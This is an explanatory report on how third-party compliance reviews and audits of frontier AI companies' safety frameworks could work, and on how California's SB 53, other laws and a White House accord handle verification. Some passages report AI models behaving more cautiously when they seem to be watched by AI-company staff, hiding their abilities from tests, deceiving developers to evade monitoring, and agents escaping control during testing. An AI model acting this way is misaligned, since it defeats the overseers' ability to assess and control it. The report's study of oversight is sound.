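An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety framework, whether the company's test results are right, and whether the framework is good enough to prevent serious harm. A compliance review covers only the first. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a review could work. By then, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission them.

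### How a company can comply and still be unsafe

Suppose a company promises that if a model scores above 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, it will release the model only with a filter that blocks at least 90% of harmful requests in the company's own trials. A new model scores 85%. The company installs a filter that blocks 92% of the trial requests and then releases the model.

A compliance reviewer would conclude that the company kept its promise. If another auditor repeated the trials and also got 92%, the test results would be right too. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an 8% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

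1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98

The framework is therefore inadequate against anyone willing to send 50 requests. A favourable compliance review would be accurate, but it would mislead readers who took it as a judgement about safety. Such reviews would also favour companies that promise little, because they can comply more easily.

Compliance is still worth checking separately from a framework's design, because a well-regarded framework means little if the company ignores it. Experts who disagree about how much risk is tolerable can also agree about whether a company ran a test before a release.

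### Turning a promise into something testable

A company might commit, much as OpenAI does for biological weapons, to having strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. A reviewer can't test that commitment as written. "Reaches" could refer to a test score or to a decision by the company's leaders. Giving a business partner an early version may or may not count as a release, and nobody has said which safeguards are strong enough.

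Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company, or a firm it hires, could first break each commitment into objectives, which are the outcomes that must hold, and then into controls. A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure whose presence a reviewer can check. For this commitment, the testable version might be:

*Before anyone outside the company could use a version of a model, leadership recorded a rating for it. If the rating was High, or the company could not rule out High, every safeguard on its list was working on every route of access from the first day.*

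A company that writes controls has to settle ambiguities early. If OpenAI had written controls for its rule on misalignment safeguards, it would have had to decide, before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready for release, whether the rule covered models without long-range autonomy.

The company could also write controls that are easier to meet than the promise. A careful reviewer would compare the controls with the published text and agree on them before looking at any evidence. Some commitments are too vague to turn into controls, and Homewood and colleagues expect that reviewers may have to report that they can't determine compliance. That finding would help readers because it identifies promises that the company could hardly break.

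### Gathering the evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, helps show whether the company has a process for carrying out its policies. Reviewers get operational evidence by interviewing staff or watching them work. Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests of the model.

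A review of the commitment on biological weapons would need all four.

| What must be true | Evidence | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership rated each version before outsiders used it | Dated decisions, system logs | Compare the date of the rating with the first outside request |
| The company tested the version it released | Test logs, digital fingerprints of models | Match the tested version to the released one |
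| Safeguards worked on every route of access | Settings, monitoring records | Send harmful requests through a sample of routes |
| Leadership considered its advisers' views | Recommendations, replies, interviews | Ask the advisers privately whether the record is accurate |

A single document is weak evidence because someone could write a decision memo in April and date it 3 March. The date is more convincing if the advisers remember the meeting, people discussed it in emails that week, and the logs show the first customer request on 10 March. Several people would have to cooperate and alter separate systems to fake all of that.

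### Choosing a sample

Suppose the company released three major models during the year through 240 routes of access, including a public app, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The reviewer can examine the decision records for all three models, but she has time to test the safeguards on only 60 of the routes, which she picks at random. If safeguards were missing on 12 of the 240, the chance that she would find at least one of them is

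1 − (180/240 × 179/239 × … × 169/229) ≈ 0.97

If only one route lacked safeguards, the reviewer would miss it three times out of four, and an attacker may need only that one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The reviewer should therefore also test routes that look risky, such as customised models and partner previews. She would have to report those results separately, because routes chosen for their risk can't show how common failures are overall.

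Her sample also depends on the company's list of routes, which may be incomplete. She could check the list against customer accounts and billing records for missing routes.

### Recording exceptions and giving an opinion

Suppose 59 of the 60 routes pass. On the remaining route, a partner used a preview for four days before the company switched on the filter. The reviewer records what should have happened, what did happen, how many people had access, the cause and the company's reply. Based on one failure in 60, she estimates about four failures among the 240 routes, with a 95% interval of one to 19. She should then ask the company to check the other 180 routes and retest some of them herself.

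She also finds that the advisers' recommendation for one model has no date, so it is unclear whether leadership had the advice before it decided.

She might conclude that the company kept this commitment during the year, under the version of the framework then in force, except on one route for four days. She would add that she couldn't confirm when the advisers gave their recommendation on one model. She would state moderate confidence because she tested a quarter of the routes and relied partly on the company's list of them. She would also say that she did not judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

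If she does this work after the year ends, she can only report the four-day lapse. A review before each release might prevent such a lapse, but Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist anything that could delay a launch. They suggest that a company could name some key areas in advance and promise to delay certain releases until it complies in those areas. Without such a consequence, a company could receive an unfavourable opinion and change nothing.

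### How sure can the auditor be?

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how far to rely on an auditor's opinion. Miles Brundage, of the AI auditing organisation AVERI, and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI companies.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
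| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of logs, decision records, compute records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
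| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. In one of the paper's sample conclusions, she reports that she "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A level 2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. A compliance review needs at least level 2 because it compares what a company did with what it wrote. Yet Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice.

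In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and level 3 possibly in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They think states might one day need level 4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty", but price seems unlikely to be the main obstacle for a leading developer. A $1 million audit would be about 0.01% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025. A small company might find even that too expensive, and an audit would also take up staff time at any company.

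Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason to be careful with their general case for auditing. There is less reason to doubt their account of what each level misses, because it makes the cheaper audits look less attractive.

### What outsiders have seen so far

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a company grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. The outside testers of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, examined the model and its safeguards. Their work helps readers judge OpenAI's test results but doesn't show whether OpenAI followed its framework.

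Evaluators embedded in a company would see much more. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

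Amodei also acknowledged the limits of Anthropic's own reports, writing that although they run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A commentary in Fortune (2026) had similarly argued in August that outsiders have no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

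Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic says the evaluators can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

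Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The table compares three arrangements at Anthropic. The entry for risk reports describes the rules in its policy.

| Outsider | Access | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, assessing the speed of AI research in October 2026 | Confidential evidence from Anthropic | METR says it takes no funding from AI companies | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
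| Reviewers of risk reports | An almost unredacted report | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic | Reviewers comment publicly within 30 days |
| Accenture, as embedded evaluator | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays directly | Evaluators may publish, but Anthropic may redact some information |

Only the embedded evaluators would have enough access for a full compliance review. A reviewer of a risk report can judge whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but would need test logs and decision records to check the facts behind it.

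An embedded evaluator's access and long stay resemble level 3 in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues. But level 3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit, that several accredited auditors take part, and that an oversight body receive the full reports. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture does not meet the payment condition.

### Who should pay?

Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that it is odd for a company to make both points in one announcement. Anthropic went further in a proposal for legislation. According to The Decoder, it wants large developers to use at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and it wants a rating and assignment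 system to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that, at a minimum, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings.

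Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. In an earlier partnership, Anthropic and Accenture agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that designs Claude-based products for businesses. OpenAI also has a multi-year partnership with Accenture to help companies deploy its AI agents. A report that found serious faults at either developer could make it harder for Accenture to sell these services.

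There are still some reasons to expect honest reports. Accenture's clients rely on its advice about AI, so its business would suffer if they learned it had hidden a danger. Its work for Anthropic is also not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks. If two evaluators examined the same commitment separately, each would risk embarrassment by overlooking a breach that the other reported. But this works only if they don't share their conclusions before reporting and Anthropic can't replace the stricter one.

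Anthropic was also discussing a pilot in which METR would use its own funds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This answers the concern about payment but not about personal ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. Karnofsky, for example, has worked on safety frameworks both with METR and at Anthropic.

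If AI companies paid evaluators through a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, someone would have to run the fund. Companies that controlled it could favour lenient evaluators as a group. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

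At the estimated price, the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years would pay for as many as 200 level 2 audits a year. Either the money covers much more than audits, or the estimate is far too low.

### Who decides what the public learns?

Amodei's terms give evaluators the right to publish, but Anthropic can redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He says a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei's reply is, in effect, that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects redactions to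 be "a political and commercial question".

Chiodo's position seems too strict, because publishing some details would help thieves or terrorists. But Amodei's rule is hard to apply when a finding is both embarrassing and sensitive. If an evaluator discovered that Anthropic stored its model weights carelessly, the company would have a good security reason to redact the details and a commercial reason to redact the whole finding.

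A partial solution is to publish the verdict without the evidence. For example, the evaluator could report that the company failed its commitment to protect model weights without saying how. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors give full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could check whether the redactions were justified.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks by reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use.

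Secrecy can also make a review more candid. Nuclear plant operators around the world review one another through an association that keeps the results confidential, although a plant may announce that a review took place. Homewood and colleagues think staff may cooperate more openly if the results won't become public. But outsiders learn almost nothing from such a review, so it is more useful for helping a company improve than for proving that it kept a promise.

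### Can evaluators work beside the staff and stay critical?

Chiodo and Edwards also worry that evaluators who work in a company's offices will lose their independence. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents won't help them without it. Both of his points are reasonable, and a company could address them by keeping a few long-term evaluators who understand its systems and having a separate team, with no friends at the company, recheck a random sample of their work. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between an auditor and an AI company, so that evaluators aren't hoping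 for a job from the people they assess.

Employees may also withhold information from reviewers. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may fear retaliation or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. They also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when everyone shared the reward. An employee who owns shares in an AI company similarly benefits from a smooth release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys should help. It would also help if the company stated clearly in writing what employees may tell reviewers.

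### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. By that standard, hardly any organisation could audit a leading developer. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm in 2025, and none was strong in both compliance reviews and AI.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
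|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms, such as Accenture | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about whole categories, so they may be unfair to individual firms. Accenture's Faculty specialises in AI and probably deserves a higher rating than "low". Its lack of a record in compliance reviews could be a bigger problem, because checking a company's commitments is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

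Homewood and colleagues suggest combining a Big Four accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm, which would suit the review described above. The accountants could sample the routes of access and compare dates, and the AI specialists could test the safeguards and judge whether the company had drawn out the model's full ability. Chiodo's requirement makes most sense for the specialists' part, because an auditor can check whether leadership approved a model before its release without knowing how to train one.

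In a combined team, each firm may assume that the other has checked something. Brundage and colleagues propose making a lead auditor responsible for the whole opinion.

### Can the methods keep pace with the models?

An audit opinion can go out of date within days. A company may give a model new tools, relax a filter or send some users to a different version, and any of these changes could undo a safeguard that worked when the auditor tested it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of settings that change often. A serious incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would trigger a new review.

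Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Embedded evaluators who test a model from a staff account may therefore see better behaviour than customers do. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to detect.

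Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both records of ordinary use and deliberate tests. The records can show whether a promised filter worked for real customers, but only tests can show what a model could do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

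This difficulty affects questions about compliance less than questions about test results. For example, a model's behavior under observation doesn't affect the date on which leadership approved its release. But many commitments apply only if a test shows that a model is dangerous, and if the model hides its ability, that condition never seems to be met. The reviewer would correctly report that the company had followed its framework, even though the safeguards the model needed were missing.

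## What must companies disclose or have audited by law or agreement?

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI company that ignores its own safety framework can be breaking California law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies choose their own safety rules but requires them to follow those rules. New York, Illinois and the European Union also have laws on the most capable models, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The laws and the accord differ most in whether anyone outside the company must check what it did.

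### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

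The law concerns catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

A company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the internal use of its models. The law doesn't specify what the thresholds or safeguards should be. But once a company has published its choices, it can owe up to $1 million for each violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for this penalty.

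When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The company must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these internal-use summaries.

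A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore still remove a promise that is about to become burdensome, and outsiders may be reading an outdated version for up to a month.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A company must report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none did. The Attorney General may depend heavily on employees to learn about violations, which include a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior, but not if they tell a journalist.

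Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

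### How the other regimes compare

New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice places similar obligations on companies that sign it, as Gallagher notes.

| Regime | What the company must publish | Must it follow the framework? | Who may check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and a report with each new model | Yes | Attorney General, with no required audit | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
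| New York, RAISE Act | Framework | Yes | Attorney General | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summary of the framework, under the code | Signatories of the code commit to it | European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement since August 2026 |
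| White House accord | No audit results | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. A company with that revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes, while an EU fine of 3% of its turnover would be about $600 million. But the EU's fines are for breaches of the AI Act, and the code is only a voluntary way to show compliance with it. A company that broke a promise in its framework would probably owe an EU fine only if it had also breached the Act.

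Illinois goes further than California on audits, because its SB 315 requires independent ones every year from 2028. Annual audits can still lag well behind releases. For example, an audit at the end of 2026 would come almost 11 months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

California also passed laws on independent assessors in 2026. Such laws could ease the serious shortage of qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal law would depend on methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Illinois will face the same difficulty, but its 2028 date leaves some time to prepare.

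### Why a company might file a thin framework

A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to put less in it. Suppose one company files 40 precise commitments and another files five, and that each commitment has a 5% chance of failing during the year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

for the first company and

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

for the second. The first may well be the safer company, but it is nearly four times as likely to break the law.

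Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but did not file its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because, in her view, the company designed the document to be easy to follow. Gallagher was presenting the Midas Project's case against the companies, but the distinction between Anthropic's binding document and its voluntary one doesn't depend on her opinion of the company.

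Anthropic's stated reason was that the two documents have different purposes. The compliance framework explains how the company meets the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary account of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements. This argument is reasonable, because if every detail of the voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, Anthropic's lawyers might remove many of them, and readers would know less about the company's plans.

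The separate filing probably made little difference to Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped about two months later. Even if Anthropic had filed the full policy, SB 53 would have let it remove the promise as long as it published its reasons. The separation matters more for commitments still in the voluntary policy. For example, the Attorney General would find it hard to penalise a missed deadline for a risk report as a breach of the compliance framework.

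SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could therefore still face a penalty, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

OpenAI now has two documents as well. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The top cyber tier in the legal document has almost the same definition as "Critical" in the voluntary one. But OpenAI's most demanding promise, to halt development at that tier, appears only in the voluntary document. The legal one requires only that OpenAI not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which OpenAI determines.

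In the legal document, OpenAI also promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code, but makes no matching promise for California. The document allows OpenAI to consult outside experts but does not require it to.

### The complaint over Astra

Even a cautious framework can expose a company to accusations of breaking the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year, including with the release of GPT-6 Astra. In February, the group had also accused OpenAI of breaking the law over the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

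OpenAI's legal framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for every category except harmful manipulation. But OpenAI listed no tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. It assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

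The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical and comparing the two definitions shows that this corresponds to the top tier. It matters more for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so readers can't infer the missing tier from a published rating.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under its framework, so if OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to summarise the result publicly. If it didn't do the assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework, which commits it to evaluating models before deployment and reviewing the tiers for each category.

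The wording gives OpenAI some defences. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and doesn't clearly promise to publish a tier for each model. The law doesn't require the word "tier", so OpenAI could argue that its system card covered the same risks under other headings. The complaint that labels are missing is therefore weaker than the complaint that an assessment is missing.

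OpenAI did not use these arguments in its reply to *Fortune*. It said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said the legal document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. The reply explains why OpenAI has two documents, but not why it published no loss-of-control rating.

If the Attorney General agreed with the Midas Project, the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If it instead counted each of the three tiered categories separately for each release, the maximum would be $9 million.

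By early December, the state had apparently taken no public action on this complaint, though it had acted on the wider pattern of incidents. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and around the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws but mentions neither SB 53 nor Astra. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

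### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control, according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
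3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't put any federal agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors, a standard of independence or a method of testing. Companies don't have to publish the audit reports, and the accord doesn't require a board that receives a bad report to delay a release.

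On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. Its board committee "will aim to" meet by the same day to review compliance.

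These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 White House pledges, which had no deadlines. If a company hasn't named an auditor by January, outsiders can reasonably ask why. But an auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January for the standards it is supposed to audit, which the company itself will write. The board committee could also hold its first review the day those standards are due, before the auditor has had time to test anything.

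Anthropic may already have met the deadline for hiring an auditor, because it named Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September. The accord doesn't rule out firms that have other business with the company, so the objections to Accenture's independence would not stop the appointment from counting.

### Can consumer-protection law enforce a public promise?

A company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the practice. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The law can apply to a blog post or a press statement as well as a document filed under SB 53.

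California Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on this idea. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To win on the deception claim, the state would have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, which is very close to the comparison an auditor of a framework would make.

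The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. That is far less than SB 53's maximum, but a court may find many more violations. If it counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would bring a defendant's penalties to $1 million. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, either of which could cost OpenAI much more than a fine under SB 53.

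OpenAI denies that it has been careless about the problem. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court had ruled on the state's allegations at the time of filing, and such lawsuits can take years.

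The case also suggests that legal powers don't guarantee access to evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the state is right, it did not get the complete record of incidents that an auditor would need, even with a subpoena.

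Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over autonomous cyberattacks and similar incidents. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked for a court order rather than money. Such groups can't sue for penalties under SB 53.

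The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken promise under the White House accord as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as an advantage of public commitments because it gives a voluntary agreement some force without detailed regulation. But the accord doesn't define "robust" controls, so the FTC would struggle to prove that a company lacked them. The FTC would have an easier case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

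Cato also worries that the vagueness gives the government too much freedom to decide whom to punish. A company can't be sure that a favourable audit will protect it, and a new developer that never signed the accord has made no commitment that it could break.

### Flexible rules, or rules written by those they bind?

Supporters of SB 53 defend its flexibility as a way to learn. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. They propose that companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. They regard SB 53 as a first step and think California needs better ways to evaluate models and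 learn about serious incidents.

The complaint over Astra supports part of this argument. The Midas Project could point to a missing assessment only because OpenAI had published a list of the risks it would assess. Without that list, outsiders could have called the system card incomplete but would have had no written standard to compare it with.

Verification is much less developed than the rest of the approach. Companies submit summaries of risks from internal use to the state in confidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on critical incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. The reports might show that incidents are becoming more common, but they won't show which company broke its framework.

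The Carnegie report discloses that some of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser works at OpenAI. These moves don't undermine their reasoning.

Gallagher argues that the companies will converge on the weakest rules if they write the standards themselves, even with audits. She accepts that legislators are badly placed to write technical standards for such a fast-changing technology. As an alternative, she points to American accounting, where an independent non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would define the results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

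Her criticism of self-written rules is convincing, but a standards body for AI would first have to choose measurements that the field hasn't agreed on. In the meantime, legislators could take the simpler step of requiring every threshold in a framework to have a named test, a number and a stated response, all chosen by the company. Companies could still choose weak numbers, but readers could see that they were weak and tell when a company had broken its commitments.

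Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the law's requirements before they have produced much evidence.
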